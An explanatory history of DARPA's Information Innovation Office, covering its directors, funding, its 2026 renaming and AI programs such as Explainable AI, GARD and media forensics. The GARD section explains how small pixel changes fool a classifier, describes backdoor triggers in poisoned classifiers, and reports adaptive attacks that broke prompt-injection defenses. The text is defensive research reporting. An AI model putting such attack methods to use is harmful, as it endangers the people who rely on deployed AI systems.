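# DARPA's Information Innovation Office and its artificial intelligence programs

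## What is DARPA's Information Innovation Office, and who has led it?

The Information Innovation Office (I2O) is a division of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military. Since 2010 the office has run much of DARPA's work on artificial intelligence (AI) and cybersecurity. Under Kathleen Fisher, who became director in 2022, it oversaw most of the agency's AI-related computer science, according to The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site. Six people have directed the office. On 20 May 2026 DARPA renamed it the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), the name of a predecessor that dated from 1962.

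### How DARPA works

The United States created DARPA in response to the Soviet Union's 1957 launch of the satellite Sputnik, which caught the country off guard. DARPA still says its mission is to "create and prevent technological surprise". It is an independent agency inside the Department of War (the name the Defense Department now uses), and outside teams do most of its research.

DARPA has six research divisions, which it calls technical offices: Biological Technologies, Defense Sciences, Information Processing Techniques, Multi X, Strategic Technology and Tactical Technology. The boundaries between them are loose. In an interview for Federal Times' *What is the I2O and how does it fit in* (2015), an I2O official described the office as part of an "information ecosystem" of machines and the programs that run on them, and said it tends to focus on software and algorithms.

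Each technical office has a director and a group of program managers. A program manager is an expert on a temporary appointment who conceives a research program, selects the teams and oversees their work. Some are on loan, such as David Gunning, who came to I2O from the government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in December 2015, according to an archived DARPA staff list.

A DARPA program has a fixed end, set goals and several teams that compete or cooperate. These teams, called performers, are universities, companies and laboratories that DARPA pays to do the research. DARPA looks for them through broad agency announcements (BAAs), which are public calls for proposals that cover either one program or a whole office. Each office groups its priorities under a few headings, called thrust areas. If a program works, the last step is transition, the handover of its results to a military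 service, another agency, a company or the public. The I2O official gave Federal Times the example of address randomization, a defense that shuffles where software's parts sit in a computer's memory so that an attacker cannot predict their location. DARPA did early work on it, software companies adopted it, and the government then benefited by buying their products.

Many programs never get that far. The same official expected a certain rate of failure and wanted to spot failing programs early enough to stop them. When asked how the office weighs costs against returns beforehand, the official said that a problem does not belong at DARPA if anyone can fully work out its costs and benefits in advance.

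### From the first IPTO to the merger of 2010

J. C. R. Licklider, who led the first IPTO from 1962, wanted people to work with computers directly. The office's first major venture was time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. *DARPA's IPTO had Formidable Reputation* (Norberg, 1997) describes how the office then turned to sharing among different machines, for which its staff designed ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. ARPANET used packet switching, which cuts data into small blocks and reassembles them on arrival. Robert Kahn, who worked in the office, and Vinton Cerf, then at Stanford University, later designed a protocol for joining separate networks, which they published in 1974. AI was another main line of work, and Norberg, who wrote a history of the office, claims that the field "virtually owes its progress to IPTO support and leadership". He attributes the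 office's success largely to hiring able researchers and giving them unusual freedom to design, fund and manage projects, much as program managers do now.

A reader of DARPA's own short history would think that this office lasted until 2010. DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office* credits it with running the agency's information technology programs for "nearly 50 years". But there was a long gap. In June 1986 DARPA merged the first IPTO with its Engineering Applications Office to form the Information Science and Technology Office, according to the archival record in SNAC's *United States. Department of Defense. Information Processing Techniques Office*. Norberg also ends the story in 1986. (The starting date is a little soft too. SNAC has the name IPTO only from 1964, when the agency split an older office for behavioral science and command-and-control research in two.)

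DARPA revived IPTO in the early 2000s, after about sixteen years without it, under a slightly different name, the Information Processing Technology Office. "Techniques" was back in the name by the time of the 2010 merger. In *DARPA's New Cognitive Systems Vision* (2002), Ronald Brachman, the revived office's director, and Zachary Lemnios, his deputy, wrote that DARPA had "recently re-energized" IPTO. A DARPA biography of Brachman also describes the office as "newly reconstituted". Brachman and Lemnios date the end of the original office to 1985, a year earlier than the archival record, which gives a month and is probably more accurate.

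The revived office made AI its main focus. Its managers wanted "cognitive systems". In a release from the period, DARPA said such systems would reason from stored knowledge, learn from experience, explain themselves, take instructions in ordinary language and cope with surprises. Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020) write in *Integrated Artificial Intelligence Systems* that one DARPA project of that decade, the Personalized Assistant that Learns, produced Apple's Siri. Brachman and Gunning had both worked at DARPA, so they were partly judging their own agency's work.

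In 2010 DARPA combined this office with another, the Transformational Convergence Technology Office (TCTO), to form I2O. TCTO's work is hard to establish. One of the few records of it is a line in DARPA's list of research contracts for fiscal year 2009, which shows that TCTO paid a contractor $25,000 for a program called AACE. The reason for the merger is also unclear. DARPA's short history gives only the date. Daniel Kaufman led the merger, but his biography in SXSW's *DARPA* (2014), a festival listing for one of his talks, also gives only the date. Any claim that the merger was a deliberate turn toward AI or cybersecurity would be a guess.

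### The directors

Kaufman came to DARPA in August 2009 to run IPTO and became the first director of I2O in August 2010. He was not a computer scientist; according to SXSW's biography, he had been a corporate lawyer, then joint chief operating officer of Dreamworks Interactive, a games venture of Microsoft and the DreamWorks film studio, and later a video game producer and designer. During an earlier stint at DARPA, he had run Real World, a system that let soldiers build simulations of their own missions on replicas of actual terrain. As director, he helped set the office's direction in cybersecurity and in analysing very large data sets. He also became its public face, appearing on television to explain Memex, a search engine that looks for illegal activity on the dark web. His last day was 12 June 2015, and he left for a Google research lab under Regina Dugan, a former head of DARPA, as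 Otto reported in *‘DARPA Dan’ joins Google’s mobile lab as deputy director*.

Brian Pierce filled in as acting director after a year as Kaufman's deputy that ended in June 2015, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Brian Pierce*. John Launchbury became the permanent director in September 2015, a little over a year after he had joined DARPA as a program manager. According to an archived DARPA biography, he shaped the office's research in programming languages, security, privacy and cryptography. He also came up with the often-repeated division of AI into three "waves". Before DARPA, he had been a professor of computer science and had founded Galois, a company that uses mathematical methods to make software more secure. He returned to Galois in 2017 and is its chief scientist, according to the company's *John Launchbury*.

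Pierce became director sometime between Launchbury's departure and March 2018, when NDIA's *Brian Pierce, Ph.D* (2018) listed him in that role for a conference of the defense industry's trade association. According to RSA Conference's *Dr. Brian Pierce*, he was a chemist by training and had spent most of his career at aerospace and defense companies, including Hughes Aircraft and Raytheon, with five years in between as deputy director of DARPA's Strategic Technology Office. He left in 2019. An admiring biography in *Strategic & Futuristic Technologies, Innovation, Patents*, from sparks & honey, a consulting firm he advises, describes his AI work as starting from "human-machine symbiosis", the idea that a machine should be a partner to people and more than a tool. This is weak evidence that he set a new direction. The official who spoke to Federal Times in 2015 had already included partnership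 between humans and computers among the office's aims, and Licklider had hoped for much the same in the 1960s.

William Scherlis led the office next, from September 2019 to May 2022. He was a computer scientist from Carnegie Mellon University, where he had directed the Institute for Software Research for 12 years. He had also worked at DARPA before, as a program manager and senior official. During that earlier period he helped define the concept behind computer emergency response teams, which coordinate the response to cyberattacks and now exist in more than 90 countries. It is hard to tell what he changed at I2O, because DARPA's *Dr. William Scherlis* describes his duties as director but no particular shift in the office's research. After stepping down, he spent four months as special assistant to DARPA's director and then returned to Carnegie Mellon.

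Fisher had been Scherlis's deputy since October 2021 when she succeeded him in May 2022. She had earlier been a program manager at I2O from 2011 to 2014, on leave from academic life, according to DARPA's *Kathleen Fisher*. There she created High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a program that applied formal methods to military vehicles. Formal methods start from an exact specification of what software must and must not do, and then prove mathematically that the code meets it. The official who spoke to Federal Times said I2O tested the approach on an unmanned helicopter, the Little Bird. Engineers hardened the operating system and communications software on its mission computer, left a plug-in camera's software unchanged, and then gave attackers full control of the camera. The proof ruled out any path from the camera into the critical software, and the attackers found none. The official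 said the method suited programs of tens of thousands of lines of code, perhaps approaching hundreds of thousands, and that the proof would not protect against anything the engineers forgot to rule out in the specification.

The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for software that finds and repairs security flaws, ended during Fisher's time as director. In February 2026, she became chief executive of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Britain's closest equivalent to DARPA, according to SXSW London's *Kathleen Fisher*.

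Patrick Lincoln has been director since October 2025. He came from SRI, a research institute where he led the information and computing sciences division, and his interests include formal methods, computer security, privacy and AI, according to DARPA's *Patrick Lincoln*. The most recent dated source for his tenure is DARPA's announcement of the new name on 20 May 2026, which quotes him as director.

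Launchbury, Scherlis, Fisher and Lincoln all made their names in programming languages, software assurance or formal methods, fields whose central concern is whether a program can be trusted to do what its designers intended. None came up mainly through machine learning. Their backgrounds may help explain why the office has so often been interested in whether AI is reliable, though no director has said so.

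### The renaming of May 2026

DARPA renamed two offices on the same day, for quite different reasons. The Microsystems Technology Office became the Multi X Office because its old name was becoming a hindrance. The office's director, Whitney Mason, says in the DARPA podcast episode *What's In a Name?* (2026) that when a program manager proposed a way to extract every element from any ore at high purity, a member of her staff objected that this was not a microsystem.

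In its announcement, DARPA (2026) presented the name IPTO as a reminder of the years when the agency began to study the core principles of computing and communication, and as a sign that it wanted to focus on them more sharply again. Lincoln said on the podcast that he wanted to reconsider the foundations of AI and other fields. His deputy, J. F. Mergen, added that people who love computers and networks already know the name.

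The clearest addition to the office's work is what DARPA calls megasystems, such as supply chains and power grids. Lincoln's examples on the podcast included a swarm of a million drones. The parts of such large systems can interact in ways nobody designed, and the office wants first to understand this behavior and then to control it. Lincoln also hopes to bring in new performers, including startups that have never thought of the government as a customer and companies in fields like agriculture and pharmaceuticals. He would hire program staff from outside computer science, and a degree is not essential.

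Much else stayed the same. AI and cybersecurity are still two of the office's three thrust areas, and according to the announcement, the office would "remain true to its information innovation remit". The office would look for gaps in what AI can do, but Mergen ruled out building new foundation models, the large general-purpose models that AI companies train at great expense. Lincoln wants algorithms that could succeed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that would need so little power that they could run on a handheld device. "The name is not going to change us," Mergen said, though he thought it might change how the staff think about their responsibilities.

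The only immediate practical effect was on applicants, because DARPA put I2O's office-wide BAA on hold during the change. A spokesperson promised refined requirements within weeks, according to DefenseScoop's *Why DARPA just renamed and reshaped 2 key technology offices*. The spokesperson also said the transition was complete and that DARPA did not expect to change its other technical offices in the near term.

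DARPA's *About the Information Processing Techniques Office* now uses "SI" where readers would expect "AI", because Executive Order 14434, which President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026, directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the new term covers whatever US law already defines as AI. The office's "SI" research is therefore AI research.

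## How does the office choose its AI research, and how much does it spend?

The office's research mostly starts with its program managers, whom it hires largely for their ideas. A candidate writes a short pitch that answers three questions: what are you trying to do, how do people do it today, and what is new about your approach that might make it work? The questions come from the Heilmeier Catechism, a checklist named after George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA in the 1970s. In a question session that DARPA (2024) later published, an official explained the third question with the transporter from *Star Trek*. A pitch for a transporter could describe what it would do and how people travel now, but it couldn't answer the third question because nobody has grounds for thinking that a transporter is possible.

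Because appointments are temporary, the office replaces roughly a quarter of its people every year, and its interests can shift quite fast without a formal change of strategy.

### From idea to transition

A manager with an unproven idea can first run a seedling, a small study that DARPA describes as moving a concept from "disbelief" to "mere doubt". The idea then goes to the Tech Council, which approves money for new programs. For budget reasons, a single office launches each program, even when two share the work.

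In late 2023, DARPA's leaders wanted to speed up these early steps. At an event for applicants, officials complained that new managers often spent a year studying an idea before proposing it, and asked for "messier, earlier, half-baked new starts". They wanted managers to propose a "minimum viable program", the smallest effort that could confirm or refute the central hypothesis. If the hypothesis held up, DARPA would provide more money.

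After approval, the office announces the program, holds a one-day event for interested teams, and usually asks for a short abstract before a full proposal. It then signs contracts, visits the teams and evaluates their work periodically. In *DARPA I2O Demystified*, Keromytis (2017) told academics that a manager has great discretion once a program starts. He also warned them that a program exists to solve a problem, with research only as the means.

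A program can end early if companies overtake it. Fisher, then the office's director, said at the 2023 event that the office would stop such work and do something else. Programs seem to fall short more often in transition, when the technology is supposed to move into military use. DARPA had funded at least eight programs on making software more secure, and in 2024 someone asked why they had not broken the cycle of attacks and repairs. An official answered that each manager had to line up the military's requirements, money and users personally, and that one could expect only one or two programs to complete the transition. DARPA has since added a Transition Council, which gives further money to programs whose technology already works.

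I2O also tried handing over results continuously, without waiting for a program to end. In Constellation, a joint effort with US Cyber Command, staff look through the office's programs for anything of immediate use, and contractors then harden and document it for military operators. In 2023, officials still called this an early experiment.

### One program: Mapping Machine Learning to Physics

Mapping Machine Learning to Physics (ML2P) is a small program that studies whether developers can predict how much energy a machine learning model will use, and then trade a little accuracy for lower consumption. DARPA's *Mapping Machine Learning to Physics (ML2P)* gives the example of a drone, whose sensors, motors and software share a limited power supply. A slightly less accurate model might be worth using if it let the drone fly farther.

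Developers usually tune each stage of a model's life separately, from the choice of data to the chip that runs it, and lose information about energy as they do. *Mapping Machine Learning to Physics (ML2P)* (McShea, 2025), the program manager's presentation introducing the program to applicants, gives the example of a trained model that researchers moved from a graphics processor to a reconfigurable chip. The average time per prediction fell from 9.565 to 1.35 microseconds, with no loss of accuracy. But the researchers found this by trial and error, without a theory for choosing the chip in advance. The usual industry measure, operations per second per watt, is not much help either, because a vendor can count one multiply-and-add as two operations or assume that every part of the chip is always busy.

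ML2P's hypothesis is that existing hardware can do better if developers keep this information. Teams measure energy in joules at every stage and record, in machine-readable form, how a choice at one stage affects consumption at another. They then search for designs that minimize energy and error together. The result is a range of designs, called a Pareto frontier, where saving more energy means losing some accuracy. Users pick the design that suits the mission. Teams may use any kind of model, including large language models, but new hardware is out of scope.

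DARPA issued the solicitation for Mapping Machine Learning to Physics (ML2P) on 23 September 2025. The work has two 12-month phases, with a decision after the first on whether to continue. The total budget for all teams is $5.9 million, according to Sweetspot's *Mapping Machine Learning to Physics (ML2P)* (2025), an automated summary of the solicitation by a contract-tracking service.

McShea set two numerical targets, each with three deadlines:

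| Deadline | Accuracy in predicting energy use | Remaining gap to the minimum energy |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2026 | 60% | under 90% |
| April–June 2027 | 80% | under 75% |
| October–December 2027 | 99% | under 50% |

To illustrate the last column, suppose that today's best method uses 100 joules for a task and the theoretical minimum is 20. The gap is 80 joules, so by the final deadline an ML2P design should use less than 60 joules (the minimum plus half the gap) while performing equally well. The first deadline may slip, because proposals were not due until 17 December 2025.

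The minimum itself is the weak point. McShea's team calculates it with an adapted version of Linpack, a benchmark in which computers solve systems of linear equations. The minimum for running a model is the energy of a single row computation, and for training one it is the energy of a single matrix operation that turns an untrained matrix into a trained one. An applicant objected that machine learning does not need to solve linear equations. DARPA (2025) replied that the operation is representative of machine learning workloads, which is more an assertion than an argument. The teams also choose the hardware and the matrix size for the calculation, so they have some influence over the standard DARPA uses to judge them. As a safeguard, each team must deliver one unit of all its processing and measuring equipment to a separate evaluation team, which repeats every result, including the minimum.

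DARPA planned from the start how the research would reach users. The teams it funds have to publish their code, algorithms and tutorials on sites that programmers already use, such as scikit-learn, and DARPA treats a restrictive license as a significant weakness in a proposal. Success therefore depends more on whether outside programmers want the software than on finding a military buyer.

### Ideas that fit no program

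People with an idea outside the office's existing programs and other calls can respond to the office-wide BAA, according to *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide*, a notice from the New Jersey Institute of Technology to its researchers. DARPA paused the old BAA during the renaming and issued a new version, open for a year, on 22 June 2026.

Applicants must send an abstract first, and only those whom the office invites may submit a full proposal. DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026) strongly encourages them to talk to a program manager before sending the abstract. Reviewers begin by rejecting abstracts with "generic, boilerplate, or broadly aggregated content". They judge the rest on the technical idea, the team's ability and the cost, in that order. In the previous announcement, from November 2025, the office also required an abstract but promised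 an explanation to everyone it turned down, whereas it now tells applicants who fail the initial screen only that they failed.

The office will consider proposals outside its thrust areas, but it excludes work that would mainly improve on what already exists. It can fund research through ordinary contracts, grants or more flexible agreements.

Small companies can also get funding through DARPA's main small-business research program, for which the agency set aside $113.4 million in fiscal 2024, according to its *I2O Office Wide Proposers Day* (2024). A company typically gets about $250,000 for a six-month feasibility study, then $1.8 million for two or three years of further research. Because DARPA ties the topics to its existing programs, this funding is better suited to companies that can contribute to a manager's idea than to those with an unrelated idea of their own.

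### How the priorities moved

AI was not a separate thrust area in 2015 or 2017. By 2024 it came first in the office's list.

| Date | Thrust areas |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Empowering people; trustworthy computing and information |
| January 2017 | Cyber; analytics; symbiosis |
| November 2024 | Proficient AI; confidence in the information domain; advantage in cyber operations; resilient, adaptable and secure systems |
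| November 2025 | Transformative AI; resilient, adaptable and secure software and complex systems; offensive and defensive cybersecurity and privacy; fighting in the information domain |
| June 2026 | AI innovation and execution; inherent security and privacy; resilient megasystems |

In 2015, an official from the office told Federal Times that empowering people covered better communication with computers, data analysis, and tools for finding useful code among the huge amount programmers had already published. Two years later, Keromytis listed 41 programs: 22 in cyber, 16 in analytics and only three in symbiosis, the heading for human-machine partnership. One of the three was Explainable AI. The count somewhat understates the office's interest in AI, since analytics included work on machine translation and on detecting doctored images.

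The office based its main argument for more AI research on John Launchbury's division of the field into three waves. In the first, experts wrote rules by hand, as in tax preparation software. This worked well for narrow tasks, but writing the rules was slow and expensive. In the second, computers learned statistical patterns from large datasets. DARPA (2018) complained that these systems needed too much good data, adapted badly to changing conditions, came with few guarantees and could not explain their results. The office hoped for a third wave, "contextual adaptation", in which machines would understand a situation, reason about it and adjust when it changed.

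Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), a later I2O program, is a practical example of this. It combines neural networks, which learn from data, with symbolic reasoning, in which a program works through explicit rules and facts. The network can process messy input such as camera images, while engineers can inspect the symbolic part and possibly prove things about it. In Launchbury's terms, ANSR is an attempt to reach the third wave by combining the first two.

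DARPA funded the idea through AI Next, a campaign announced in September 2018 and worth "more than $2 billion" over several years. Part of that money was not new, because DARPA's announcement included existing programs. *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency to Invest $2 Billion in Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the engineering society ASME, instead described the sum as up to $2 billion for new programs over five years. DARPA's *AI Next* gives a total of about 50 programs.

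The money was not all I2O's. DARPA gave no breakdown by office, but its *AI Next Campaign* includes work on chips, prosthetic limbs and biomedicine among the agency's AI efforts, and other offices handle most of those subjects. The campaign had five areas: new military uses, reliability, defenses against adversarial attacks, faster and more efficient computing, and new algorithms. It also funded short AI Exploration projects, which were meant to start within three months of a call for proposals and show within 18 months whether a concept was feasible. DARPA now lists the campaign as complete.

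The three-wave scheme was more useful for justifying funding than for predicting progress. Second-wave methods achieved much more than the scheme implied, and in a 2024 presentation the office credited the "amazing progress" in machine learning to computing power and data. Large language models can explain themselves and adapt to new instructions to some extent, though not with the guarantees that DARPA wanted. "Third-wave AI" still appears in DARPA's *Information Innovation Office (I2O) Office-Wide* (2025) as a means of repairing software, but it no longer appears in the thrust descriptions of June 2026.

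Because companies were moving so quickly, the office began trying to predict what they would do and to work on something else. In 2023 it decided against research on models that combine text with images and sound, because it expected industry to develop them anyway. Instead it considered how a model might handle information at several levels of secrecy, which matters more to the military than to most customers. In 2024 it checked its predictions. As it had expected, companies had combined several kinds of data and connected models to outside databases and tools. They had also reduced false and harmful answers, though the office called the improvement brittle. They had not produced models that kept learning by adding data, and work on understanding what a model knows was still in progress.

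The office was worse at guessing how fast AI would advance. Fisher told applicants in 2023 that progress in the leading models was slowing a little, which gave the office some "breathing space", but the slowdown did not last.

Two concerns from this period, energy use and control of AI systems, carried over into the office's 2026 priorities. AI Next had already aimed to get more computing from less power, and by 2024 the office was calling the resources that leading models needed "unsustainably high". ML2P followed in 2025, and the 2026 AI thrust opens with a call for "vastly more energy-efficient" systems. On control, the office was shorter of program managers in AI than in any other specialty in 2024, and it wanted people who would think about artificial general intelligence, whether it posed an existential risk, and how to defend against "agents run amok". In its 2025 announcement, the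 office asked broadly for systems that "behave ethically and morally". The 2026 version includes the explicit aim of reducing the "misalignment of machine actions and human interests".

In 2026 the office dropped the separate heading for its information domain, which covered propaganda, faked media and digital tracking. Applicants will probably take this to mean that such work is a lower priority, but the office may still support it, since it accepts ideas outside its thrust areas.

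### What the office spends

DARPA has $4.322 billion for fiscal 2026 and has asked for $5.039 billion for 2027, about 17% more. The office's share is unclear because DARPA does not appear to publish totals for individual offices. The public budget divides the money by type of research into program elements, each of which can pay for work in several offices.

The nearest substitute is a breakdown by subject in the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), a White House report to Congress. These are its main figures for DARPA, in millions of dollars:

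| Subject | 2024, actual | 2025, estimated | 2026, proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 322.3 | 323.9 | 241.8 |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 185.4 | 261.9 | 195.6 |
| Electronics for computing and networking | 677.2 | 730.8 | 1,001.2 |
| All computing and networking research | 1,270.1 | 1,363.0 | 1,469.6 |

AI research made up about 8% of DARPA's roughly $4.1 billion budget in 2024. ML2P, at about $3 million a year, would be less than 1% of that AI funding.

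The president's request of May 2025 proposed cutting spending on both AI and cybersecurity by a quarter for 2026 and raising spending on electronics by more than a third. These cuts may not have happened. The council notes that agencies tend to spend more on high-priority computing research than they request. Congress has since approved DARPA's total for the year, but the supplement does not show how much of that went to AI.

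The AI figure could be higher or lower than the office's own spending, because it includes any AI research by other offices and excludes what the office spends on cybersecurity and other work that is not mainly about AI. Adding the AI and cybersecurity lines gives $507.7 million for 2024, which is perhaps a better estimate of its spending, but this sum still includes other offices' projects and leaves out some of the office's own. DARPA's AI total may also be incomplete, because the supplement has a separate table for AI work that agencies file under other subjects, such as robotics or cybersecurity, and DARPA has no entry in it.

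The error in the AI figure depends partly on whether the office runs most of DARPA's AI programs, as descriptions of it often suggest. It probably doesn't if every program that uses AI counts. In *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD*, a discussion at the Washington think tank CSIS, a DARPA speaker estimated that about 70% of the agency's programs involved AI, machine learning or autonomy. To run most of those, the office, which is one of six, would have to run more than a third of all DARPA's programs.

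The claim is more plausible for research on AI itself, but other offices do that research too. Air Combat Evolution, which developed AI pilots for dogfights, began in the Strategic Technology Office. The Defense Sciences Office started SAIL-ON, which studies how AI systems can cope when the rules of their world suddenly change. That goal closely fits Launchbury's third wave.

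## What did its programs on explanation, attacks and faked media find?

Several of I2O's AI programs studied whether people can rely on what a machine tells or shows them. Explainable AI (XAI) found that explanations help people with some tasks and hinder them on others. Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) gave researchers better ways to test defenses against adversarial attacks but did not produce a general defense. Media Forensics (MediFor) and its successor, Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), produced many detectors of faked media, but such detectors often fail on fakes from generators their developers had not seen.

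### Explainable AI

DARPA began planning its Explainable AI (XAI) program in 2015 and ran it from May 2017 to 2021, first under David Gunning and later under Matt Turek. Neural networks were becoming very accurate, but the people using them could not see how they reached a decision. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, gives the example of an intelligence analyst who must decide which of a system's recommendations to pursue. The operator of a self-driving vehicle similarly needs to know which missions are safe to leave to it.

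Eleven teams built systems for one or both of these situations. Another team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation.

The teams used three strategies. One was to explain deep networks by examining their internal workings. Raytheon BBN's team matched individual artificial neurons with things people have words for, such as wheels and handlebars. If those neurons responded to a picture, the system could explain that the object was a bicycle because it had two wheels and handlebars.

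A different strategy was to build models that people could read directly. One example is a rule list, a short series of if-then statements that a computer learns from data and a person can check line by line.

The remaining strategy, model induction, treats the model as a black box and experiments on it. For example, if a classifier labels a photograph "wolf", the software hides different parts of the photograph, records how the classifier's confidence changes each time, and fits a simple formula to the results. The parts with the most weight in the formula serve as the explanation. If those parts are the snow in the background, the user learns that the classifier relied on the snow to label the photograph.

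Gunning and Aha thought that no automatic measure could establish whether an explanation was good, so the program tested explanations on people. Participants did a task with full explanations, with partial ones, with none, or with an ordinary system that could not produce explanations. The evaluators measured whether participants liked the explanations, whether they could predict what the system would do next, how well they did the task, and whether they trusted the system only when it was right. A person may be very satisfied with an explanation and still be unable to predict when the system will fail.

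According to Turek's slide presentation *Explainable AI (XAI)*, the studies had about 12,700 participants. A researcher guided 1,900 of them, and the rest worked alone. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough that they needed help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make them do worse. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual.

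In one of the medical studies, Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a system to detect collapsed lungs in medical images and justify each answer with similar examples from its training data. Radiologists became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. They understood the algorithm, but this result does not establish that they made better diagnoses.

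Some explanation methods also improved the AI itself. A technique from the University of California, Berkeley, called guided zoom, compares the part of an image behind a network's answer with the evidence the network used for that answer in training, and corrects the answer if the two don't match. Turek reports these accuracies:

| Images to classify | Ordinary network | With guided zoom |
|---|---|---|
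| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% |
| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.3% |
| Aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% |

The gains look small, but they amount to about 15% fewer errors on birds and 11% fewer on dogs and aircraft.

Carnegie Mellon researchers used an XAI tool to look for poisoned classifiers, in which an attacker has planted a trigger, such as a colored patch, that makes the classifier err. As of September 2020, a person with the tool did better than existing automated systems. The researchers also found that an attack did not require the exact trigger, so people other than the original attacker could exploit a poisoned classifier.

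In a 2019 paper, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued against relying on after-the-fact explanations of black-box models when the stakes are high. She reasoned that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong, because one that always agreed with the model could replace it. If it agrees 90% of the time, it misleads users in the other 10% of cases, and they don't know which cases those are. She recommended models that people can understand directly. She also reproduced a DARPA chart in which the most accurate methods are the least explainable, and called it fictional. Gunning and Aha had labeled the chart "notional", meaning it did not plot real measurements.

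The program had a partial answer to this. Interpretable models were one of its strategies from the start, and the rule lists that Gunning and Aha cite as an early example come from a paper that Rudin co-wrote. Gunning and Aha also wanted to give developers a range of options and hadn't claimed that one approach was best. But much of the program's work explained black boxes after the fact, and better performance by users does not prove that an explanation is faithful to the model. Rudin's advice is easiest to follow with data such as criminal records or loan applications, where each column already means something, and harder to follow with the video and vehicle control that XAI's teams worked on.

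Some of the program's own researchers were critical too. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models* concludes that many agents trained by trial and error seemed to perform well but were extremely brittle and could not be explained usefully. Models of cause and effect allowed richer explanations, but it was not always obvious how to present them. The "bad mental models" in the title are those of the human participants.

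Much of the program's software went into a public toolkit, XAITK. The program was somewhat ahead of the field in insisting on testing with users. A 2025 survey, *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, still describes research that had focused mainly on algorithms, with more attention in recent years to whether the explanations work. Language models have made that harder to judge, because they can produce a fluent explanation for anything, and it may satisfy a user without describing how the model reached its answer. Interpretability is now among the subjects of AI Forge, DARPA's effort with AI companies.

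### Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception

DARPA (2019) introduced GARD with the example of a stop sign that someone has slightly altered. A person would still see a stop sign, but a self-driving car's software would classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, and the car would accelerate through the junction.

A simple model shows how such an attack can work. Suppose the model multiplies each pixel value *x* in an image by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

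*score* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

An attacker who knows the weights can change every pixel by a tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score then rises by ε(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|). Nobody would notice the change in any one pixel, but an image has many thousands of pixels and the effects add up. Neural networks are more complicated, but an attacker can work out whether to raise or lower each pixel in much the same way. Later attacks needed less and less knowledge of the system.

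Hava Siegelmann was GARD's first program manager, and Bruce Draper later took over. When the program began, researchers had already published dozens of attacks and defenses, but a typical defense worked only against the attack it was designed for. An attacker who knew about the defense could change the attack. GARD therefore aimed to develop a theory of why machine learning is vulnerable, build defenses against broad categories of attack, and make tests more realistic.

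The tests are the best-documented result. DARPA's *GARD* lists four public resources from researchers at Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research:

- Armory is a testbed that runs a defense against known attacks in set scenarios. Other researchers can repeat the test or change the scenario.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a software library that supplies attacks and defenses. It began outside GARD, and the program developed it further.
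- APRICOT is a set of images for studying adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that make software misidentify objects in a real scene.
- Google Research's self-study material contains "test dummies", sample defenses built on common ideas.

According to DARPA (2021), ART covers altered images as well as poisoning of the training data, extraction (copying a model by studying its answers) and inference (using those answers to learn about the private data behind the model).

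GARD's four resources help people find out whether a defense works, but none of them is a general defense against attacks. Despite its name, the program did not guarantee that AI would resist deception. In an interview for Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, Draper called methods for defending trained models "brand new". Researchers can prove narrower claims, for instance that no change below a certain size will alter how a model classifies a particular image. Such a proof does not cover larger changes, which a vandal could make with a sticker.

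The problem has since spread to language models, where the attack may be a sentence in a web page or an email. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that they had broken 12 recent defenses, most with an attack success rate above 90%. Many of the defenses' designers had reported attack success rates near zero because they had tested against attacks that did not adapt to the defense. GARD's designers had complained of much the same weakness in testing in 2019.

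DARPA's successor program, SABER, focuses on attacking AI-enabled military systems under realistic conditions to find out how vulnerable they are. This goal is more modest than guaranteeing that the systems can withstand attacks, and probably more achievable.

### Media Forensics and Semantic Forensics

MediFor began in 2016, when people still made most faked pictures with editing software. Its teams looked for traces of editing in images and video. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested the teams' tools every year from 2017 to 2020. To make the tests realistic, people manipulated images by hand, often in several steps. They recorded each step so that the evaluators knew exactly what had changed and where. The main image test grew from 4,000 images in the first year to 20,000 in the last.

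Fiscus, Guan and colleagues (2020), in *2020 MediFor Challenge Evaluation Overview*, report the final results. They use a measure called AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine file. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. They also report how many fakes a detector finds if it may wrongly flag 5% of genuine files. These are results from leading systems when they had to judge every file:

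| Task | AUC | Fakes found at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spot a manipulated image | 0.81 | 44% |
| Tell whether one image contains part of another | 0.60 | 13% |
| Spot a manipulated video from the video alone | 0.92 | 27% |
| Spot a manipulated video with its metadata | 0.99 | 94% |

The image detector would be hard to use on a large scale. If 100 of 10,000 images were fake, it would find about 44 of them and wrongly flag 495 genuine images, or roughly 11 false alarms for every fake it found. The result is far better for video with metadata, the technical information stored in the file, but only two teams entered that test, and metadata is easier to alter than the picture.

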